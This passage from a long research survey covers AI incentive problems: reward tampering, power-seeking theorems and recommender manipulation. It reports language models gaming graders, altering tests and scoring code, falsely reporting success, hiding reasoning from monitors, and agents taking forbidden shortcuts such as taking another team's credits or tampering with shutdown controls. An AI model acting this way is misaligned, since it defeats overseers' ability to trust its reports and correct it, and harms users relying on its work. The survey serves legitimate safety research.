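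$$A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2,$$

where $O_2$ is the observation and $\Theta^O_2$ determines how it reflects the world.

One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The designer can then reward the agent only for a sequence of moves that completes the task without visiting a picture square. Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a function that rewards only one policy is of little use, because the designer could program that policy directly.

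Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that plans well has to keep track of the real diamonds so that it can predict what it will see if it later removes the pictures. After taping on four pictures, it still believes the goal area is empty, so a reward function based on its beliefs gives it no reward.

For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The agent could also change the model that produces its beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function designed for the first would misinterpret the second. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no incentive to influence this model if the model affects the world only through the agent's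 actions and the agent ignores how a new model would change its later behaviour. An agent that considers those changes may have reason to preserve its model, even when its designers want to improve it.

### Judging new experience by old values

The 2019 experiment described the reward function to the agent in advance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) develops a version for agents that have to learn the reward function. When the agent receives a reward that differs from its prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower.

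In Opryshko and colleagues' version of Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary agent learns to exploit the switch. The new method rejects the experience that would teach the agent to do this, because a goal area full of rocks is bad according to the agent's earlier estimates. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. They also proved that if the estimated score of a policy is always within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, an experience the method accepts can make the trained copy worse by at most $2\varepsilon$.

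The method did no better than ordinary training unless the agent began with some experience free of reward hacking. In a world where putting on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the method worked only with a model that tracked the real tomatoes, which is close to what Hibbard's remedy requires. It would fail in the racing boat example, because the agent would learn from the start that boosts are valuable. It also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. A simpler approach, which keeps the initial reward model frozen and accepts all experience, did equally well on five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where that model contained errors.

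### Language models and their graders

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of whether language models would tamper with their reward in the strict sense. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task with access to code that appeared to compute its reward. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model without this training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. The files that the model edited played no part in its actual training, as *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out.

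By 2025, commercial models were exploiting their graders without any such preparation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported many cases involving OpenAI's o3. METR first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the tasks where it had found cheating. This uncovered many more cases, because many attempts at cheating had failed to produce a high score.

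Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's comparison of prompts. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and 70% when it asked the model not to reward hack. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

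Rates of reward hacking remained high on some tests in 2026. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model tested the same way, and METR did not consider its score a reliable measure of its ability.

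In most of these cases, the model games the reward or searches for the answers and leaves the grader unchanged. There is less evidence of models altering the grader. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the report that Anthropic (2026) published with Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system to give perfect scores. On coding problems with no honest solution, the same model cheated 37.5% of the time under one condition and 20.0% under another, less than any other model in the comparison.

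The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. A false report of success resembles input tampering because it distorts the information the user relies on to judge the work. None of these rates measures whether a model values reward for its own sake, which researchers have tested separately.

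Further training doesn't necessarily stop models from gaming their reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds to text and found that leading models gamed several of them without any training on the task. Reinforcement learning didn't correct this in smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models soon settled on a strategy that earned a good visible reward and never reached the safe one.

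The mitigations that Rogero reviews include none of the formal remedies. Developers mainly try to make tests and training tasks harder to exploit. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Another method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that exploits a test is still following instructions. This reduces the spread of bad behaviour to other situations, but the method has known gaps.

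A developer can also grade a finished program with a clean copy of the tests that the model cannot reach. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, this would mean counting the diamonds by the original rule. This achieves some of what current-reward-function optimisation is meant to, but it protects the reward function instead of removing the incentive to change it. Everitt and colleagues expected such protection to fail against sufficiently capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. During training, the models had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months. OpenAI patched the system and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to use it.

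Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write before they act, to help detect reward hacking. But if they penalise a model for what the monitor finds, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating, much as the apple-collecting agent learned to get past its detector.

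## Theorems on how many reward functions favour gaining power, from 2019

The analyses so far examine what a single given objective favours. Often the exact objective is unknown, because the agent is still learning it or has not been built yet. Omohundro had such cases in mind when he informally claimed that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises this claim by keeping the environment fixed, varying the reward function, and determining which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

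### The smallest case

Suppose an agent has two moves. One leads to a single end state, A, where it stays forever. The other leads to a junction, where it can choose between two more end states, B and C. Only the reward of the final state counts, as it does for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. If the rewards of A, B and C are drawn independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, each state has a one-in-three chance of being the best, so moving to the junction is optimal with probability 2/3.

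With $k$ end states beyond the junction, the probability is

$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is about 91% for ten end states and 99% for ninety-nine. If A stands for being switched off and the others for things a running agent could bring about, most of these reward functions favour avoiding the off switch. None of them contains a term for survival. A usually loses because there is only one of it.

The result also depends on how much the agent discounts future reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares A with the junction itself. Each is the better choice under half of the reward functions, however many end states lie beyond the junction.

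### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the current state's reward, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front converts the total to a per-step value, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Attainable utility preservation, Turner's earlier penalty, discourages changes in a similar quantity.

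With uniform rewards, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. (This equals the earlier probability only because the rewards are uniform.)

The move that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move keeps three lasting outcomes within reach and another keeps only two of the three. The first move leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal because it is a longer route to the two shared outcomes.

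### The symmetry argument

The main theorems apply to any reward function and cover every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every starting function, it is optimal under at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative is. The theorems don't assume that rewards are drawn independently, which is not how real reward functions arise.

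*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can be eaten by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and that these outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Being eaten is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and reaching a fruit is best in the other four. The share of orders that favour a fruit is again 2/3, this time without any assumption about probabilities.

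The general theorem compares two actions, each the only way into a separate region of the environment, one small and one large. Suppose swapping some pairs of states turns every course of events available in the small region into one available in the large region. Then entering the large region is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as entering the small one.

The proof swaps the rewards of the paired states. If a rearrangement makes the small region strictly better, the swap makes the large region strictly better, because the large region then offers everything that made the small one attractive. Different rearrangements stay different after the swap, so each one that favours the small region has its own counterpart that favours the large region. Therefore, at least as many rearrangements favour the large region as favour the small one.

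Two regions rarely match exactly. For agents that maximise average reward, Turner and colleagues require a match only between the states or cycles where the agent could end up, because rewards collected on the way there don't affect the long-run average. Such agents therefore tend not to end up in any one particular state if they could stay in others instead. Researchers often model shutdown as a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids it.

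By the same reasoning, Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. The vase robot's reward function, which favours smashing the vase, is therefore atypical.

These results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power tends to disempower other agents.

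### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. They treat an agent, or the process that trains it, as a procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter can always switch its choice from the first set to the second. If $n$ different rearrangements do this without overlapping, at least $n$ times as many parameter settings lead to the second set as to the first. This extends the $k/(k+1)$ result from the small case to any retargetable procedure.

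A perfect maximiser is retargetable, and so is a simple learner that tries out actions and then repeats the best, but an agent that always makes the same choice is not. Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are hard to find, to show that competence matters too. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards for collected items can make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay in the first room for a key if the key is worth more than a sword found elsewhere, and will leave if the two values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. They call the extension to real-world agents speculation.

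A trained agent may also pursue something other than its training reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so these functions include rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. Training does not determine which the agent learns.

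They then put the agent in a new situation with a shutdown action. Shutdown gives its reward once, while the agent can revisit some other states. Suppose shutdown is worth 6, another state is worth 2 per visit, and discounted visits to that state add up to 2.5. The agent prefers shutdown, by 6 to 5. Swapping the two rewards makes it prefer the other state, by 15 to 2. The agent saw neither state in training, so both reward assignments fit its training equally well. With $n$ such states that the agent can revisit, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

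Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it at random from the compatible ones. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it saw in training. The strongest of these assumptions are the random choice of goal and the inability to reach any training state, and they asked for later work to relax them.

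### Whether the count predicts behaviour

The idea behind the theorems is central to the case for catastrophic risk from AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith examines the hypothesis that strategic, intelligent agents will by default have reason to gain and keep power, and that this could permanently disempower people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems give this conclusion little support. Even if power helps with many goals, some agents may not pursue it. Money helps with most people's goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. A catastrophe would require agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

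Thorstad also objects that the theorems give a reason to expect an agent that already has a harmful plan to resist being switched off, but don't show that an agent would form such a plan. In the theorems' sense, an agent gains power whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

The count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but training does not. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, this person would prefer to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues had already accepted part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they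 added that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful kinds of power-seeking.

Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial answer, since it counts only goals that fit the training. It still assumes that the rewards of unseen states are interchangeable, which critics doubt because an agent that has learned to avoid harm in one place may avoid it elsewhere. Thorstad points out that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, rejected the suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up the trials. However, a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will act during a task. Other models kept exploiting their graders after METR asked them not to cheat.

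*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce misaligned goals. A capable model with such goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. The paper does not prove this prediction, but if it is right, good behaviour in training is poor evidence of good goals.

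Thorstad's most damaging example leaves the theorems intact and changes the environment. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can, for instance, count sheep but never leave. In the small case, if A becomes eight dream states with independent rewards while B and C stay as they are, the probability that the agent has reason to enter Dreamland is 8/10. If this is right, adding dream states is an easy way to make agents harmless. The objection that an intelligent agent would value all the dream states alike requires giving up counting states, since the probability falls back to 1/3 if the eight rewards are always equal.

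The example shows that the 2/3 figure depends on how the model divides the world into states and on whether those states' rewards vary separately. It does not show that shutdown is attractive. A defender could argue that an agent's possible effects on the world vary in more ways that matter to its goals than sheep-counting does, but this is a claim about goals, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such claims.

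Keeping options open is also different from seizing resources. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that intelligent agents have some tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering people might remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also be biased towards keeping options without being biased towards making them as secure as possible.

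### A partial defence

Gallow also warned that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then the claim that power is useful is true by definition and uninteresting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers this objection and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument with a more general model. An agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected value of some utility function over the final outcomes. Tarsney draws the utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no pattern of values, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good.

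Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the other's range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. For example, in one position the agent might be able to raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others, while in another it can raise any one of them to 60%, leaving 20% for each. The second position is better whichever outcome the agent likes best. Tarsney adds that the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the better position, so the result can be used to predict something about behaviour.

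Survival fits the model fairly well, since a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Resources such as money and computing power fit less well, because they rarely help with every goal. Most real choices also open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no notion of power of this kind can rank all of an agent's options, so the result predicts nothing in many situations. The result is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

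That claim is narrower than the title of Turner and colleagues' paper suggests, but it still covers the case that worries people most. Tarsney leaves open whether alignment will be hard and does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain about the designer's preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They do not count random goals. Their objectives are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes and not the actions that led to them.

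Performance is defined as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the values of two kinds of failure. In the first, a robot follows an untrained policy, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The best such policy has value $V_0$. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises an arbitrary objective. It would rearrange the world into something nobody wanted, with a typical value near zero.

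Let $\epsilon$ be a small number just above the average value of optimising an arbitrary objective, with an allowance for variation. Let $p$ be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. To stay above the threshold, the objective must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\epsilon}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

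bits of information about the designer's preferences. The bracket reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable, so it must rank a safe one first in each of roughly $1/p$ different cases.

With $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the total is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues consider a case with far larger numbers, a coding agent whose outcomes are long records of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would need to specify millions or billions of them. The bracket grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, so it gets that large only if safe outcomes are an extremely small share of all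 outcomes.

The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, which is why learning from feedback works. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound could stay as large, based on a special case in which the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, so their claim that the results apply to any objective from current AI development depends on an assumption they have only begun to relax.

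Their third theorem is more encouraging. However few bits the designer supplies, some objective does better than $V_0$ if the agent pursues it weakly enough, provided that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version or stop training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as the agent works, which their theorems don't cover.

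### Measuring shortcuts in language models

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often language-model agents take a step that is useful but normally forbidden. The study used seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of credits, and the agent can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can tamper with the controls that are about to shut down its virtual machine. Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, making 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the system after each run, and the researchers adjusted two results by hand.

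The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The table gives the count for each version, out of 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 (1.9%) |
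| Same, with critical stakes and an existential framing | 3 (1.4%) |
| Vague rules | 14 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The two versions that allowed the shortcut account for 18 of the 86 cases, so the overall figure does not measure only rule-breaking. Those versions also provide the best evidence about motive, because the models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it was no longer useful. But the shortcut was useful for the task they had been given, and the benchmark does not test whether agents with many different goals would take the same step, as the theorems would suggest. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

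In most cases the model tried the official route first. When that route was blocked in the credits task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on blocked versions of the three tasks with the most shortcuts. Either giving them an approved way to report the obstacle or reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4.

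## Influence as a means and influence as a by-product, from 2022

A model that takes another team's credits to finish its task is using them as a means, whereas the vase robot breaks the vase only as a by-product of its task. The 2021 incentive theory had a concept for influence used as a means, the instrumental control incentive, but none for harm that is a by-product of good performance. Research on side-effect penalties and research on causal diagrams therefore developed largely separately. Carey introduced the missing concept, the impact incentive, in a 2024 Oxford thesis and used it to compare these penalties with path-specific objectives, a 2022 remedy that makes an agent ignore selected effects of its actions.

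### A test for by-products

An impact incentive compares what optimal policies do to a variable with what some baseline policy does to it. Let $X_\pi(\varepsilon)$ be the value that $X$ takes under policy $\pi$ when the random inputs are $\varepsilon$. Given a baseline policy $\pi'$, a distance measure $\delta$ and a threshold $c$ above zero, there is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

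$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(X_\pi(\varepsilon),\,X_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c.$$

Suppose the baseline for the vase robot is standing still, and the distance between two policies is 1 if the vase is broken under one and whole under the other. Every optimal policy breaks the vase, so its distance from the baseline is 1, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. If the baseline were a clumsy robot that always breaks the vase, there would be no impact incentive, so the choice of baseline matters here as it does for penalties.

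The graphical criterion for an impact incentive on $X$ is that directed paths lead from the decision to both $X$ and a utility node. The two paths can be separate. If the decision can't reach $X$, $X$ has the same value under every policy. If it can't reach the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero. When both paths exist, a model that copies the decision along each of them has an impact incentive.

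As printed, Carey's definition applies only to variables that the decision cannot affect, which would make every distance zero. This restriction looks like a slip, because the theorem that proves the criterion requires variables that the decision can affect.

An instrumental control incentive needs a single path that runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Any variable that passes this test also passes the test for impact incentives. The vase passes only the impact test, because no arrow leads from it to the robot's reward. The impact test is much easier to pass. An agent's decision nearly always affects its utility, so in practice the test rules out only variables the agent cannot influence. Determining which of the other variables actually change requires numerical information.

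### What an agent intends

People usually judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm, and researchers have tried to define the difference for machines. In 2018, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed that an agent intends to influence something if guaranteeing that influence anyway would leave the agent no reason to prefer its policy. Carey calls this additive intent and pairs it with a mirror image, subtractive intent.

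Both compare a chosen policy $\pi^*$ with a worse one, $\pi'$. For additive intent, one gives the worse policy the effect on $X$ that the better one has, and checks whether it catches up:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[U_{X_{\pi^*}}\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

For subtractive intent, one takes that effect away from the better policy and checks whether it loses its whole advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_{\pi'}}\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

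In the small recommender, the expected clicks are $0.4+0.3\,O-0.1\,D$, where $D$ is 1 for a provocative post and 0 for a neutral one, and the user's opinion $O$ equals $D$. The provocative post gets 0.6 expected clicks and the neutral one gets 0.4. There is additive intent to influence the opinion because a neutral post would get 0.7, more than the provocative post's 0.6, if the user's opinion had shifted anyway. There is also subtractive intent because a provocative post that left the opinion alone would get 0.3, less than the neutral post's 0.4.

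An agent can have additive intent without subtractive intent, and vice versa. Suppose a user clicks if either the post is provocative or their opinion has shifted. A neutral post with a shifted opinion would do as well as the provocative post, so there is additive intent. But a provocative post with an unchanged opinion would still get the click, so there is no subtractive intent. If a click requires both, there is subtractive intent but no additive intent. When no single variable makes up the difference, the definitions use a smallest set that does, and the agent counts as intending to influence each variable in the set.

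The graphical criterion for both kinds of intent is the same as for an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) contains the proof for additive intent, and Carey extended the proof to subtractive intent. Intent differs from the incentive because it depends on the agent's model of the world rather than on how the world actually works. A recommender with a mistaken model of its users could therefore intend to change an opinion that its posts don't affect.

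### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed stopping a recommender from manipulating opinions by removing its reason to influence them in either direction. The more obvious approach, rewarding it for producing good opinions, requires somebody to decide which political opinions are good. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political opinions are one example. A market price is another, since the law may forbid a trader to move it on purpose. A third is the program that computes an agent's reward, because an agent that changes the program can also remove any penalty for having changed it.

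A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate variables had taken the values they would have had after some default action. With $Z$ for the delicate variables, $a$ for the action and $\bar a$ for the default, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big].$$

The action still affects the utility through every other path. In the recommender, suppose the default is a neutral post, which leaves the opinion at 0. The neutral post then scores 0.4 and the provocative one 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. An optimal agent shows the neutral post. It has no instrumental control incentive on opinion because the path through opinion no longer counts toward the utility.

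Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the imagined values. The most principled is to simulate how the delicate variables would develop if a trusted policy were in charge. Designers who can't do this could use a rule for how the variables normally change, or freeze them at their present values. With any of these methods, the values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

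Several earlier remedies are special cases. Current-reward-function optimisation and the repair Everitt and colleagues proposed for the recommender in 2021 both hold a delicate variable fixed, and counterfactual reward functions rely on a trusted policy.

An example with three possible actions shows how such an agent behaves over several steps. The agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects the 10 points. If the objective treats the person as still standing on the path after being pushed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. Farquhar and colleagues also made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. When this cleared the short path,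 the agent took it, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

They regard this flexibility as an advantage in many cases, since the agent adapts to changes it did not seek. But the same indifference means the agent would have no reason to pull the person out of the river.

### When ignoring an effect is not enough

Now suppose that opinions have no effect on clicks, but people are more likely to click on a provocative post. Let expected clicks be $0.4+0.1\,D$. The provocative post earns 0.5 and the neutral one 0.4, and the provocative post still moves the user's opinion from 0 to 1. There is an impact incentive on opinion, relative to a baseline of neutral posts, but no instrumental control incentive. Holding the opinion at 0 changes neither score, so a path-specific objective doesn't change which post the agent chooses.

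A penalty works in this example. If the recommender loses 0.2 for each unit of change in opinion, the provocative post scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the recommender chooses the neutral post, which scores 0.4. However, opinion now affects the score, and Carey points out that an impact penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the variable it protects, because the agent has a reason to keep that variable near its baseline.

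| Objective | Neutral post | Provocative post | Reason to control opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks depend on opinion | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Same, path-specific | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Same, with penalty | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Clicks don't depend on opinion | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| Same, path-specific | 0.4 | 0.5 | No |
| Same, with penalty | 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |

The new incentive can lead the agent to resist changes made by other people. Suppose a friend is about to persuade the user, which would move the opinion to 1, and the recommender can prevent the conversation with a distracting post that reduces its clicks by 0.05. If the penalty measures change from the user's starting opinion, letting the friend speak scores 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and distracting the user scores 0.35. So the recommender distracts the user, just as agents with a starting-state baseline took the sushi away from the customer.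 An inaction baseline removes this incentive because it already includes the friend's influence.

Designers sometimes want an agent to resist changes in users' opinions. Carey imagines political activists who post extremist content on a platform whose owners want the recommender to suppress it. Penalizing the recommender when opinions move away from a chosen standard gives it a reason to do so. An agent with a path-specific objective would have no such reason, and would let opinions drift whether the user had met a good argument, found a new hobby or fallen for propaganda.

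Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already observed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that having no reason to change people's preferences differs from having a reason to preserve them. They thought having no reason to change them was often better, since preferences also change in response to evidence.

A penalty suits cases where the designers can say how the variable ought to behave. If nobody can say this but deliberate manipulation would be dangerous, a path-specific objective is more suitable. It also needs the variable to be what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that influence without a purpose is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences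 from many directions. But they know of no general way to prove that a system is stable, and a system is not stable if the content that interests a user most also happens to radicalise them.

### Opinions that nobody can observe

Both remedies rely on facts about situations that never occur. A path-specific objective requires the number of clicks a provocative post would get from a user whose opinion had stayed where a neutral post would have left it. Once the user has seen the provocative post, that opinion can no longer be measured. Farquhar and colleagues note that no experiment can determine the quantities their method needs without further assumptions, except for effects within a single time step. A simulator can supply these quantities because its programmer can set the opinion by hand.

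A penalty based on the distance between each user's actual and baseline opinions has the same difficulty. Carey suggests comparing whole populations instead. A company could show neutral posts to one randomly chosen group and optimised posts to another, then measure how much the two groups' distributions of opinion differ. Carey proposes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.

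This gives up some protection. Suppose half of the users lean left and half lean right, and the recommender converts every one of them to the other side. The overall distribution is the same as before, so the divergence is zero. A designer could catch this by measuring the two groups separately, but would first have to think of doing so.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate users' unobserved preferences from records of what they were shown and what they chose. Their model predicts a user's next choice by first estimating the user's current preferences, which requires assuming a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. A designer can then use the model to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it.

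They penalised shifts relative to the user's initial preferences and to what they call natural preference shifts, the changes that would occur if the recommender chose content at random. The trained system's reward gave equal weight to the user's engagement as judged by their current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under natural shifts.

All the users were simulated, and their preferences were directions on a circle. Users chose more predictably when their preferences lay in certain regions, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving preferences there. The table gives the cumulative reward, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, for recommenders trained directly on those users. Sums may differ slightly because of rounding.

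| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by gathering users in one region of the circle, where they enjoyed content that their former selves would not have valued. The penalised version kept people much closer to both baselines. Its sum was better partly because it was trained to maximise that sum, and its engagement was 30% lower. The short-sighted recommender did not plan ahead, so it had no incentive to change anyone's preferences, yet it moved users in the same direction, though less far.

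In the more practical test, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders entirely on the learned model in place of the users, then tried them on the original users. A penalised recommender reached a sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The learned model overestimated how well the unpenalised recommenders would do, but its estimates still correctly placed them below the penalised ones. Real users would be harder to model. Carroll and colleagues also chose conditions under which manipulation increases reward, and real platforms may not meet them.

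### Incentives that training hides or reveals

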